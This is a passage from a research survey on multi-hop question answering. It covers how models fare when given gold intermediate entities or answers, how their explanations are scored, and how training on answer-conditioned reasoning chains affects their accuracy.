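*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison with Chinese questions. It tests 27 model settings on 480 three-step and 166 six-step questions, asked either whole or one step at a time with the correct answer to the previous step filled in. Every setting scored higher on the steps than on the whole questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.1% on the steps and 73.4% on the whole questions when there were three steps, and 87.5% and 69.5% when there were six. GPT-4.1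 had a larger gap on the three-step questions, with 72.4% on the steps and 48.2% on the whole questions.

You et al. infer that models handle the steps well but struggle to combine them. The scores alone do not show this, because the step-by-step score is an average over single steps, while answering a whole question normally requires getting every step right. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had an independent 87.5% chance on each of six steps, it would get all six right only 45% of the time. It actually answered 69.5% of the whole questions correctly.

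Mistakes probably cluster in the same hard questions, so the steps aren't independent. A whole question can also contain clues that the separate steps lack. One question asks for the year of death of a Russian scientist who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Vladimir Putin first became president. Three people shared that prize, and the word "Russian" identifies Zhores Alferov. A model asked only who won the prize doesn't get that clue.

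Other experiments supply whole facts instead of names, and the resulting gains are harder to interpret. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas, 2024) used QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions that each require combining two facts. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 scored 55% with the question alone and 77% with both facts. It scored 90% when the examples in the prompt also showed how to write a deduction from the facts before answering.

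Reasoning from the supplied intermediate facts may not explain this result, because accuracy hardly changed when Mehrafarin and colleagues shuffled the words inside each fact. The models were not silently restoring the sentences, since LLaMA 2 could put only 10% of them back in order when asked. Removing the words that the facts shared with the answer lowered accuracy more, from 90% to 75% for the 13-billion-parameter model. One of the two facts normally contains the answer, so a model can improve its accuracy considerably by choosing the option that the facts mention. The two models tested, LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5, are old, and newer models may depend less on this overlap.

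*KLEAR* (2026) describes a Korean evaluation project in which a model saw the gold answers to multiple-choice questions and wrote reasoning for them. The researchers then deleted explicit statements of the answer and gave the remaining reasoning to GPT-5.4. It chose the gold answer on all 150 sampled questions, compared with 118 when it had only the question and options. The reasoning clearly contained enough to identify the answer, but some of it may have simply ruled out the other options or described the right one. A perfect score doesn't show that the reasoning was true.

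### Gold entities and event graphs in MEQA

An older experiment measured both answers and explanations on MEQA, the dataset of questions about news events described earlier. One question asks how a man named Whitelaw travelled to the place where 11 people died. The intermediate entity is Belfast, and the answer is that he went there by plane. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the news article and had it write its reasoning as a series of short questions and answers before the final answer. They then added different amounts of gold information to the article.

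The simplest additions were lists of entities and lists of event triggers, the words that mark events, such as "exploded". The most detailed was a full graph of the events, showing who did what, where, and how the events were related. Answer F1 measures how closely the words of the model's answer match those of the gold answer, from 0 to 1. Completeness measures how closely the steps of the model's explanation match the gold steps.

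| Gold information added | Answer F1 | Completeness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.294 | 0.200 |
| List of entities | 0.350 | 0.215 |
| Graph of entities | 0.334 | 0.198 |
| List of event triggers | 0.312 | 0.284 |
| Triggers with participants | 0.447 | 0.348 |
| Full event graph | 0.494 | 0.421 |

The entity list improved answers a little and explanations hardly at all. This result doesn't test whether knowing the gold entity helps a model explain, because the list contained all the entities extracted from the article, and GPT-3.5 still had to identify Belfast as the linking one. The list might also contain the final answer, so it could help the model pick an answer without helping it find the link. Almost all the gain in answer F1 came from precision, which rose from 0.283 to 0.364, while recall rose only from 0.390 to 0.394, so GPT-3.5's answers contained fewer wrong or unnecessary words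 but not many more of the right ones.

Event triggers had the opposite effect, improving explanations more than answers. Many gold explanations in MEQA begin with a question about which event fits a description, and the expected reply is a trigger such as "reported". A list of triggers therefore supplies parts of the gold explanation almost word for word. The full graph supplies even more of it and also states how the events are connected. With the graph, the completeness score rose to 0.421, more than double the original, but some of that gain probably came from copying. Even with the gold graph, GPT-3.5's answer F1 was far below the human score of 0.811.

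MEQA doesn't cover the answer-given condition, because GPT-3.5 never received the final answer. Neither does an earlier test of predicted structures in *Leveraging Structured Information for Explainable Multi-hop Question Answering and Reasoning* (Li and Du, 2023). In that experiment, GPT-3.5 extracted a graph of entities and relations from the gold paragraphs and then used it to answer the question. Its answer F1 rose from 0.733 to 0.785 on HotpotQA and from 0.532 to 0.601 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions based on Wikipedia.

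Li and Du also had people judge the reasoning on 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. They found 81% of it correct without a graph and 88% with one. When Li and Du replaced the graph with a list that paired every entity with every other and gave no relations, 87% was correct, so the relations added almost nothing to the quality of the reasoning in that small sample. An intermediate structure can still help without being gold, since GPT-3.5 benefited from one it had extracted itself.

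### How a wrong entity affects later steps

When a model works from its own intermediate answers, one mistake can lead to another. If it names the wrong MVP, it may correctly recall that player's team and still give the wrong answer. Li and Du give a different kind of example, about the paternal grandfather of Princess Anne of Orléans. Without the graph, GPT-3.5 went two generations too far back and named Louis Philippe I, but with the graph it correctly named Prince Robert.

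Gu and colleagues measured how much such mistakes matter by having models answer each Omanic step twice, once with the correct earlier answers and once with their own. Without written reasoning, the average error rate on the final step was 28.3% with the correct answers and 33.0% with the models' own, a difference of only 4.7 points. The accuracy of the individual steps suggests that roughly a third of the chains contained an earlier mistake. If so, such a mistake lowered the chance of a correct final step by only about 14 points.

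The four options probably explain part of this. A model that miscounted the committees as 34 would look for an Irish party founded in 1934. Fine Gael dates from 1933 and is by far the closest of the four, so the model would probably still choose it. Open-ended questions don't let a model recover from a miscount this way. GPT-5.4 with a chain of thought chose the right option on 71% of the whole questions, but when it had to write the answer, only 27% of its answers matched exactly. Exact matching exaggerates the difference because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

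A wrong entity does more damage when the answer depends on every step. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 790 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions with two to four steps, by replacing the entities with invented ones and adding false trails to the text. For example, one question is about a museum that displays a manuscript by a man's son, and the text also describes a manuscript by his nephew in another museum. Three recent models answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. Of their wrong answers, 64% to 70% were exactly the answers at the end of the false trails, so in most failures the models seem to have made a mistake at one step and followed the false trail from there.

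The models could often answer the original questions without the evidence for every step, by remembering the answer, following a shorter route or using a cue in the wording. Tao and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and removed the evidence for one step at a time. This prevented a correct answer only 27.4% of the time on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA, compared with 94.4% on the rebuilt MuSiQue questions. The models often don't need the gold entity on the original datasets, so supplying it may change little.

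A model can also reach the right answer through the wrong intermediate entity, and a test that checks only the final answer would miss the error. In *Analysis of LLM's "Spurious" Correct Answers* (2024), Ishii, Inoue and colleagues asked GPT-4 where Ernest Gottlieb's father was born. GPT-4 wrote that his father was Leopold, who was born in Dessau. His father was actually Augustus, who was also born in Dessau.

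Ishii and colleagues read GPT-4's supporting facts for 100 questions from each of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and for 120 Japanese questions. GPT-4 answered 57 of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, but 18 of those answers (about 31%) had at least one wrong supporting fact. The share was about 14% on HotpotQA and 25% on the Japanese questions.

More than 90% of these accidental successes on 2WikiMultiHopQA and the Japanese set came from questions that compare two things. For instance, GPT-4 gave the politician Ivan Foster's birth year as 1934 instead of 1943, but still correctly said that Ian Paisley, born in 1926, was older. In 14 cases, GPT-4 correctly answered a question that required finding two intermediate people and then comparing them, but in 10 of these at least one supporting fact was wrong.

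These counts give a rough estimate of c, the chance of reaching the right answer from a wrong start. When GPT-4's supporting facts contained an error, it still answered correctly 16% of the time on HotpotQA and 30% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. When the facts were right, it almost always answered correctly. But the last supporting fact often contains the answer itself, as in "Augustus, place of birth, Dessau", which makes this second result less impressive. Ishii and colleagues also assume that GPT-4 based its answers on the facts it wrote.

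The Dessau case would also be a problem for explanations, because telling a model that the answer is Dessau doesn't help it choose Augustus over Leopold. It could write the same false rationale when given the answer, and with more confidence. The gold intermediate entity would correct this mistake but the gold answer would not, so an experiment that supplies each separately would be very useful.

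### Two-hop reasoning without written steps

An experimenter can see and replace the predicted entity in a written chain of thought. When a model answers immediately, any intermediate entity has to be in the model's internal states. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) studied this case with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A person would first think of Stevie Wonder and then of his mother. The experiment looked for a similar intermediate step by measuring how strongly the model's internal states pointed to Stevie Wonder while it processed the prompt.

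These tests separate knowing two facts from combining them. A model might know that Hield was the MVP and know his team, yet fail to combine these facts without writing them down. Telling it that Hield was the MVP would then improve its answer without teaching it anything new, so the gain from a gold entity would not measure missing knowledge.

Models do fail in this way. Gu and colleagues looked at the Omanic questions for which models got all four steps right separately. The models answered only about 60% of the whole questions correctly without written reasoning, and a chain of thought raised accuracy by 21.9 points. The 60% figure partly reflects lucky guesses on the separate steps, where a model may not have known the fact, but guessing is unlikely to explain such a large gain from writing. Writing out the steps helps a model use facts it knows but can't supply missing ones. When models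 got three of the four steps wrong, the chain of thought didn't help, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

Success without written steps also varies greatly with the type of entity. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tested 41 models on questions chosen to prevent guessing. It left out cases where the name suggests the answer, such as the country of the University of Washington, and kept harder ones, such as the country of the International Graduate School of English (South Korea). The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the intermediate entity was a country, but about 5% or 6% of the time when it was a year. Models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning.

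*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found similar unevenness. Many leading models of the time scored zero in most question categories without written reasoning, but nearly all had some success in at least half of the categories when they used it. To rule out memorized answers, the same project trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and tested whether they could combine them. These models are now old, so the Omanic results are a better guide to recent ones.

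A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Researchers can sometimes see where two-hop reasoning breaks down by using the logit lens, which shows which words the internal state at each layer makes most likely. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used it on a model trained to answer two-hop questions. By layer 5, the intermediate entity was highly probable at the point in the prompt that states the first relation, and the second hop followed in later layers. We would expect this order if the model took the two steps in turn.

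An ordinary model may not retrieve the intermediate entity at all. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,302 facts about who wrote various works, all of which it could state correctly. At the end of a phrase such as "*Hamlet* was written by", the author was among the model's ten highest-ranked words in 78% of cases. In prompts such as "The person who wrote *Hamlet* died in", the author was among the top ten in at most 0.1% of cases at the point where the name was needed, at every layer examined from 8 to 26. Although the model could state the author, it hadn't retrieved the name in a form the method could detect.

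The researchers then supplied the intermediate entity inside the model by replacing the layer 8 internal state at that point with the state the model forms when it processes the author's name. Accuracy on 758 questions rose from 27% to 39%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supplying the correct entity without adding information, since the model could already identify the authors. The 12-point gain therefore came from making information the model already had usable.

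The other 61% of answers remained wrong, perhaps partly because the model didn't know where the author had died. A conversion from one kind of internal state to the other, fitted on half of the authors, did not help with the other half. Rewriting individual facts in the training text worked better, raising accuracy on questions that used those facts from 75% to 89% in one test, but it did not make the model's other facts of the same kind easier to combine.

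## How often explanations of a supplied answer are right

A model given the correct answer can still explain it badly. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested this on two sets of multi-hop questions annotated with the correct reasoning. The models' explanations often didn't match that reasoning, even on questions the models had answered correctly without being given the answer.

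The researchers first had each model answer from the question alone and sorted the questions by whether it got them right. The model then explained the gold answer in two settings, one with only the question and answer and one that added supporting evidence.

Sorting questions by how well the model answers them helps show why its explanations fail. If its explanations are poor only on questions it also answers poorly, the same missing knowledge probably causes both failures. If they are poor on questions it answers well, the model may have found the answers without the intended reasoning, or it may be unable to write that reasoning down. Giving the model evidence supplies the missing facts, so any remaining failures must come from how it chooses and connects them, or from the scoring.

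### The reference reasoning in R4C and MuSiQue

HotpotQA marks the sentences that support each answer, but those sentences can include facts that aren't needed to answer the question. One question concerns a musician in the group Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album *Apple* came out, and asks which band he had belonged to earlier. The musician is the singer Andrew Wood, and the answer is Malfunkshun. One of the marked sentences describes *Return to Olympus* as an album by the rock band Malfunkshun, but only the fact that Malfunkshun is a rock band matters to the question.

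In *R4C*, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) had crowd workers write the reasoning for HotpotQA questions as small separate facts. Each fact links two entities by a relation, as in "Andrew Wood", "is lead singer of", "Malfunkshun". Only 45 of 256 workers passed the qualifying test. For each of 4,588 questions, three of those workers each wrote a reference, giving 13,764 in total. About two thirds of the references have two steps and the rest have more. When other workers saw only a question and its reference, they judged that they could answer the question in 95% of cases.

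To score a rationale, Inoue and colleagues pair each of its steps with at most one reference step and give each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. They choose the pairing with the highest total similarity. Dividing that total by the number of steps in the rationale gives precision, and dividing it by the number of steps in the reference gives recall. Irrelevant steps therefore lower precision, and missing steps lower recall. In their worked example, a rationale has three steps with similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, and the reference has five steps. The total is 1.9, so precision is 63%, recall is 38%, and F1, which combines the two, is 47.5%. The scorer repeats this for all three references and keeps the best match.

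*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joins simple questions into longer ones, so every long question comes with its sub-questions, their answers and a supporting paragraph for each. For example, one question asks what currency people use where Billy Giles died. He died in Belfast, which is in Northern Ireland, where people use the pound sterling. A step-by-step check can test whether a rationale identifies Belfast as the place he died and Northern Ireland as the place Belfast is in.

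Trivedi and colleagues also tried to ensure that every step was necessary. They removed the earlier answer from a later sub-question and discarded the pair if a trained model could still answer the later one. A HotpotQA question about *Armageddon in Retrospect* would have failed this test. It asks for the famous satirical novel by that book's author, and the accompanying text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a reader can find the title without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. MuSiQue's questions also tend to have more steps. Nearly half of the 2,417 questions in its validation set need three or four, according to *ConRAG* (2026).

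### Why a model can answer a question and fail to explain it

A model can get a final answer right by luck or by a shortcut, but a complete rationale needs every step. In Trivedi and colleagues' calculation, a model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes a chain of k steps with probability p^k. If it can also guess the last step correctly without the earlier ones, with probability r, its chance of answering correctly is at least r, however long the chain is.

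The same arithmetic applies to explanations. Suppose p is 0.8 and r is 0.6. On a four-step question, the model would answer correctly at least 60% of the time but get all four steps right only 41% of the time. Supplying the gold answer gives it the result of the last step, so it has three steps left to find and would get them all right 51% of the time. Explaining is therefore easier with the answer than without it, but still harder than answering the question unaided. This calculation ignores any help the model gets from working backwards from the answer, which would raise the 51%.

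The ICML result therefore seriously weakens the claim that explaining is the easier task, at least when explaining means reproducing all the reasoning. It doesn't show that supplying the answer was useless, because both of the study's comparisons concern rationales written with the answer, and neither measures how much worse they would have been without it.

Models also reach correct answers through bad reasoning when they aren't given the answer. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) examined model-written solutions to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated background knowledge. Only 19% of the solutions with correct answers had a valid rationale. This is probably an extreme case, because a guess is right half the time on such questions and the models are old. But it suggests that much of the trouble in the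 ICML study comes from the difficulty of reasoning correctly at every step, and would occur even without a supplied answer.

### Missing facts, defective paths and noisy additions

In the ICML study, incorrect rationales commonly left out key facts, used faulty reasoning or added irrelevant reasoning. Invented rationales for the answer "pound sterling" to the Billy Giles question can illustrate all three errors.

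| Type of error | Illustration | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. | Nothing connects Giles to Northern Ireland. |
| Defective path | Giles died in London, which is in England, and England uses the pound sterling. | He died in Belfast. |
| Noisy addition | Giles died in Belfast, where a shipyard built the *Titanic*. Belfast is in Northern Ireland, which uses the pound sterling. | The shipyard has no bearing on the currency. |

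The London rationale is the most worrying of these because it is complete, easy to follow, and ends at the right answer. As with Dessau in the question about Ernest Gottlieb's father, the supplied answer doesn't rule out wrong reasoning, since any place of death in the United Kingdom leads to the same currency.

A missing fact is harder to judge. The model may lack the information about where Giles died, or it may have left it out as too obvious to mention. A noisy addition can be entirely true, in which case it only wastes a reader's time or teaches a model trained on it to pad its reasoning.

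Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, sort the flaws in model reasoning in much the same way. Some steps are wrong because of bad logic or invented facts. In other rationales each step is sound, but the model has left out a necessary step or added redundant ones. The researchers point out that the mix of flaws varies from question to question, so a fix for redundant steps won't help with missing ones and could make the omissions worse.

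### Why evidence helped more on HotpotQA

Supplying evidence substantially improved the rationales on HotpotQA, where R4C provides the reference, but had weaker and less consistent effects on MuSiQue. The HotpotQA result suggests that the models had often lacked the facts, or failed to recall them, and could connect them once they had them. On MuSiQue, something other than missing facts or failed recall limited the rationales.

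The longer chains may explain the result, but only if evidence also helps less with each step, for instance because the model more often picks the wrong fact for the next step in a long chain. If evidence raised the chance of getting each step right from 70% to 90% at any length, the chance of getting the complete rationale right would rise from 49% to 81% on two-step questions and from 24% to 66% on four-step questions, a larger gain on the longer questions.

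The form of the evidence may matter more. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) notes that HotpotQA marks up to five relevant sentences for a question, while MuSiQue marks only whole supporting paragraphs. A model given a paragraph about Belfast has to pick out the sentence that places the city in Northern Ireland from others that may be about its history or industry.

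HotpotQA's evidence is also close to the reference explanations, because R4C's workers wrote their steps from those same articles with the marked sentences highlighted. Inoue and colleagues tested a simple program that joined each article's title to the main verb of each marked sentence and the phrase after it. The program ignored the question, yet it scored 55.4 out of 100 against the references, compared with 75.6 for qualified people. A model that only shortened the sentences it received would therefore achieve most of the human score. Some of the improvement on HotpotQA may be copying, particularly if the scoring gives credit for similar wording.

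A model that does well with evidence has to select from it, because copying everything would work less well. Another program extracted every relation it could find in the marked sentences. It recovered about half of the reference content, but only 11% of its output was relevant.

### When a mismatch is not a mistake

People's score of 75.6 is the best evidence that a correct rationale can fail to match a reference. Qualified workers wrote new reasoning for 100 questions, and Inoue and colleagues scored it as they would a model's. It scored 69.0 against one reference, 73.2 against two and 75.6 against three. The reasoning was the same each time, but a larger set of references was more likely to include something like it. MuSiQue provides only one chain for each question, so a good rationale is less likely to match, which might explain some of the weaker results there.

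Wording caused much of the disagreement. People scored 81.4 when only the entities counted and 70.0 when only the relations did. R4C's similarity measure counts how many characters one would have to insert, delete or change to turn one phrase into another. Suppose a rationale uses "is in" to relate a town to its county, and the reference uses "is located in". The meaning is the same, but even with identical entities the step scores only about 0.79, if one divides the number of changes by the length of the longer phrase. A step that wrongly gives someone's year of birth as 1936 instead of 1926, and is otherwise identical, scores higher, at about 0.92.

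Other mismatches occur because the explanation actually uses different steps to reach the answer. A model might explain that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in the United Kingdom and that the United Kingdom uses the pound. Every step is true and the argument is complete, but a strict check would mark it wrong for leaving out Northern Ireland.

The references can be doubtful too. One MuSiQue chain concludes that five million Germans live in Brazil, which is plausible only as a count of Brazilians of German descent. Another calls the Caribbean a "terrain feature" on which the island of Saint Martin is located. A careful model could fail to match these chains because it was more accurate than the annotation.

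People can judge rationales directly instead. *WikiWhy* (2022) introduced a dataset of more than 9,000 "why" questions with answers and rationales, and had three undergraduates judge samples of 50 explanations. They marked separately whether each explanation was complete and satisfying, whether it made sense and contained nothing untrue, and whether they preferred it to the reference. Under this scheme, the rationale that goes through the United Kingdom would pass and might be preferred to the reference. The London rationale would fail as untrue, but only if the judges noticed that Giles didn't die in London.

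So the share of rationales that fail to match probably overstates the share that are wrong. The overstatement should be largest for omissions and alternative routes, and smallest for defective paths that state something false. But wording and alternative routes probably don't account for all the failures, because providing evidence substantially improved the HotpotQA rationales without changing what counts as a match. The evidence might have brought the model's wording closer to the reference, but it also supplied facts.

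### The same rationales with and without the answer

Ling and colleagues compared the reasoning that models write for the same problems with and without the correct answer in the prompt, which the ICML study did not do. They tested four recent models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 125 problems from each of four datasets. They scored the reasoning with ROSCOE, a set of automatic measures that run from 0 to 1.

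Giving the models the answer made almost no difference. On CosmosQA, a set of reading questions about everyday situations, the score for agreement with the source text rose by 0.01 or 0.02 for every model. On GSM8K it stayed the same for two models and fell by 0.01 for the other two. Ling and colleagues conclude that flaws in reasoning come from the structure of the reasoning, not from uncertainty about the answer.

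That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Supplying the answer can't help much on questions a model would get right anyway. If a model already gives the gold answer 95% of the time, then by Bayes' rule, knowing the answer can make a rationale at most about 5% more probable. GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems are easy for models like these, so they leave little room for improvement. ROSCOE may also be too insensitive to detect an improvement. Its scores for agreement with the source, informativeness and grammar are weak evidence of whether one step follows from another, and nearly all of them fell between 0.7 and 0.96 in both conditions. A fairer test would use questions that the models usually get wrong, and have people check the steps.

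### MATCHA: explaining the model's own answer

In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied rationales for the model's own answers rather than for supplied correct ones. In their method, MATCHA, the model must state its answer before reasoning step by step. If the answer is right, the researchers change the question in ways meant to spoil the reasoning but preserve the answer, then run the model again and examine both the answer and the reasoning.

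They change the question in one of two ways. The first is to insert random fragments of text, up to a fifth of the question's length. The program then uses the model's gradients, which show how its output would respond to small changes in the input, to find replacements that change the reasoning as much as possible and the answer as little as possible. It makes up to five rounds of replacements, and DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, filters out any that change the question's meaning. The second is to leave the text as it is and shift the numbers that represent its words inside the model by between 0.5% and 3%.

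GPT-3.5 judged whether the new reasoning was correct by comparing it with the original, and a calculator program caught most arithmetic errors. The test covered five small models, all now outdated, on single-step arithmetic problems (SingleEq), GSM8K and StrategyQA. The table gives percentages averaged over the three datasets. The columns for wrong rationales count only cases where the answer was still right.

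| | Answer still right after inserted text | Rationale wrong | Answer still right after shifted numbers | Rationale wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70 | 20 | 45 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 21 | 84 | 8 |
| Zephyr 7B | 50 | 23 | 73 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58 | 6 | 31 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 53 | 21 | 45 | 34 |

Jiang and colleagues describe the models as frequently keeping the right answer while their reasoning fails. This happened in up to a third of the cases where the answer stayed right. For every model and both kinds of change, though, it was less common than the answer becoming wrong.

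Inserted text led to wrong rationales more often when problems needed longer reasoning. The rationale was wrong for 4% to 17% of the answers that stayed correct on the single-step problems, and for 9% to 47% on GSM8K. The GSM8K figures are based on few questions, because the models had to answer before doing any working and initially got only 10% to 25% right. Llama 3 8B initially got about 212 problems right, and about 31 of these ended with a right answer and wrong reasoning.

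Several features of the test make these rates uncertain. People who checked 50 examples per dataset agreed with the GPT-3.5 judge only about 80% of the time, so its mistakes could account for much of a 20% failure rate. The method checks that the original answer was right but not that the original rationale was, so some rationales may have been faulty before the question was altered. Most of the failures also didn't require targeted insertions. On GSM8K, purely random insertions left Llama 3 8B with a right answer and wrong reasoning 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the full method.

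The inserted text was sometimes more than a minor change. In one problem, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. The altered version had the fragment "amps-bal" before Jessica's name, and DeepSeek-R1 took the fragment for a fourth person who also had 2 balloons. It had answered 16, but its reasoning came to 18. That was a poor reading, though the sentence was garbled. When people compared the altered questions with the originals, they found that the meaning was preserved in 98% of the SingleEq problems, 94% of the GSM8K problems and 88% of the StrategyQA questions.

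In two of the failures, the models misread the problem while explaining a correct answer, then made their reasoning fit that answer without correcting the misreading. In one problem, Jessica spends $10.22 on a cat toy and $11.73 on a cage. Qwen 2.5 correctly answered $21.95, but in its explanation it misread the first price as $10.25 and arrived at $21.98. It then said that prices are rounded to the nearest cent and went back to $21.95. In the other, Mistral had to divide 48 doughnuts among 4 boxes and correctly answered 12. An insertion had split the number 48, and the model reasoned that 4 boxes of 4 doughnuts make 16, and that 16 divided by 4 is 12.

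However, reasoning written after an answer doesn't always support that answer. Jiang and colleagues list among their successes a problem in which Alyssa gives away 7 puppies and has 5 left. Llama 3 answered that she started with 15. It then repeatedly calculated that 7 plus 5 is 12, and each time wrote that 12 was not one of the options, although the problem wasn't multiple choice. The correct answer is 12, which the model found only while explaining its wrong answer, so this case shouldn't count as a right answer with wrong reasoning.

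## Training on reasoning written with the answer in view

Researchers often have many questions with known answers but no written reasoning. If a model can explain the answers, its explanations could become training data. Training on these explanations should make a model better at answering new questions on its own, but the explanations don't have to convince a reader or match an annotation.

### STaR and its hints

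Zelikman and colleagues built the best-known early version in 2022. STaR stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner", and it used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in a repeating loop:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for each training question.
2. A program keeps the rationales that end in the gold answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program marks the gold answer in the prompt as a hint and the model tries again. The program keeps the new rationale if it ends in the gold answer.
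4. The program deletes the hints, so every rationale appears to follow from the question alone.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on both groups of rationales, meaning that they train it further on these examples. The resulting model writes the rationales for the next round.

Without hints, the loop eventually stalls because the model learns only from questions it can already answer. Hints let it learn from harder questions too. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that hinted rationales come from P(r|q,a), the distribution of rationales given both the question and the answer, while the trained model has to work from P(r|q), without the answer. They thought P(r|q,a) might be a better distribution to search for rationales, and left the question of when hints help to later work.

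In their own tests, hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. A GPT-J model trained to answer without rationales scored 60.0%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, but hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions and the version with hints ran for ten more rounds, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of hints. Hints had the clearest effect on addition problems. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. The model also learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without hints it generally had to master shorter sums before longer ones.

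A wrong step usually produces a wrong answer, so the program discards most bad rationales, but it catches far fewer on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the experiment, the model had to say where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France. It wrote that an airport is where people wait for flights, then concluded that the answer was "train station", which it had been given as a hint. The program would keep that rationale because its answer is correct.

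In these experiments, hints both added new questions to the training data and changed how the model wrote the rationales. To separate the two effects, researchers need rationales for the same questions written with and without hints.

### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They gave a set of mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, using two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other added the reference answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it.

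The researchers kept only chains that ended in the correct answer, and only the 935 problems for which the model had produced a correct chain with each prompt. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the question-only chains and another on the answer-given chains, using the same settings. They tested both copies on new problems without supplying any answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

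| Test | Trained on question-only chains | Trained on answer-given chains |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad) | 71.7 | 44.4 |

In one run on MATH-500, the copy trained on answer-given chains failed 86 problems that the other copy solved, and solved only 8 that the other failed. The gap was larger on harder problems. Both copies scored 95.3% on the easiest of the five levels, but on the fourth level the copy trained on answer-given chains scored 74.2% and the other scored 95.6%. The AIME set has only 60 problems, but the gap there was at least 26 points in every run.

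Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training, so it had little room to improve. Training on its own question-only chains left its score where it started, while training on the answer-given chains made it worse at math it could already do.

Some of the lost points came from problems where the copy trained on answer-given chains failed to produce a readable answer within the length limit. This happened on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other copy. On problems that both copies answered, the copy trained on answer-given chains was still 9.5 points less accurate. It was trained on shorter chains but wrote longer ones when tested, averaging about 17,900 characters against 13,900.

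The answer-given chains were shorter, but their length does not explain the loss. Lee and colleagues cut each question-only chain to the length of the answer-given chain for the same problem, keeping the correct final answer. A copy trained on the shortened chains scored 95.0%.

### Stating the answer early

Suppose the problem is to find how many three-member committees a group of seven people can form. A question-only chain might count 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered choices, then divide by 6 because order doesn't matter, to get 35. An answer-given chain might start by stating that the answer should be 35, then present the same division as confirmation. Both are correct, so a program that checks only final answers would keep both.

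Lee and colleagues measured this difference with the "answer-first rate", the share of chains in which the gold answer first appears within the first fifth of the reasoning. The rate was 47.4% for answer-given chains and 26.6% for question-only chains. The question-only rate is well above zero probably because the model sometimes finds an answer quickly, and because a short answer such as 2 can appear by coincidence. The answer first appeared a median of 30% of the way through answer-given chains, compared with 59% for question-only chains.

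Training on answer-given chains also made the model state its answer early more often. On 387 problems that the original model and both copies solved, the copy trained on these chains stated its answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 45.2% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the other copy. Part of this gap arises because its chains were longer, so the first fifth contained more text. When the researchers checked a fixed number of characters from the start of each chain instead, the gap shrank to between 2 and 4 points.

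To test whether stating the answer early mattered, they split the 935 answer-given chains into those that stated the answer in the first fifth and those that did not, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. In case the two groups' problems differed in difficulty, they also trained copies on the question-only chains for the same problems. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run.

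| Problems in the group | Trained on answer-given chains | Trained on question-only chains |
|---|---|---|
| 438 with an early statement of the answer | 64.2 | 94.0 |
| 497 without one | 86.2 | 94.8 |

The chains with early statements did 29.8 points worse than their question-only counterparts, and the rest did 8.6 points worse. Over three runs, the early group lost an average of 16.9 points more than the other group. The problems themselves did not cause this difference, since the question-only chains worked about equally well for both groups.

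The researchers then cut the line that first stated the answer in each of the 438 early chains. The median cut was 302 characters, about 1.4% of the chain. A copy trained on the edited chains scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points (83%). The 83% figure is uncertain because the comparison uses the run in which training on the unedited early chains gave the lowest score. The other two runs on those chains scored 71.8% and 66.0%.

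The chains written with the answer given seem to have contained plenty of usable reasoning, because removing one line repaired so much. Most of the damage probably came from teaching the model to state an answer before working it out. That is harmless when the prompt contains the answer, but at test time an answer stated that early can only be a guess.

### How the prompt asks for the reasoning

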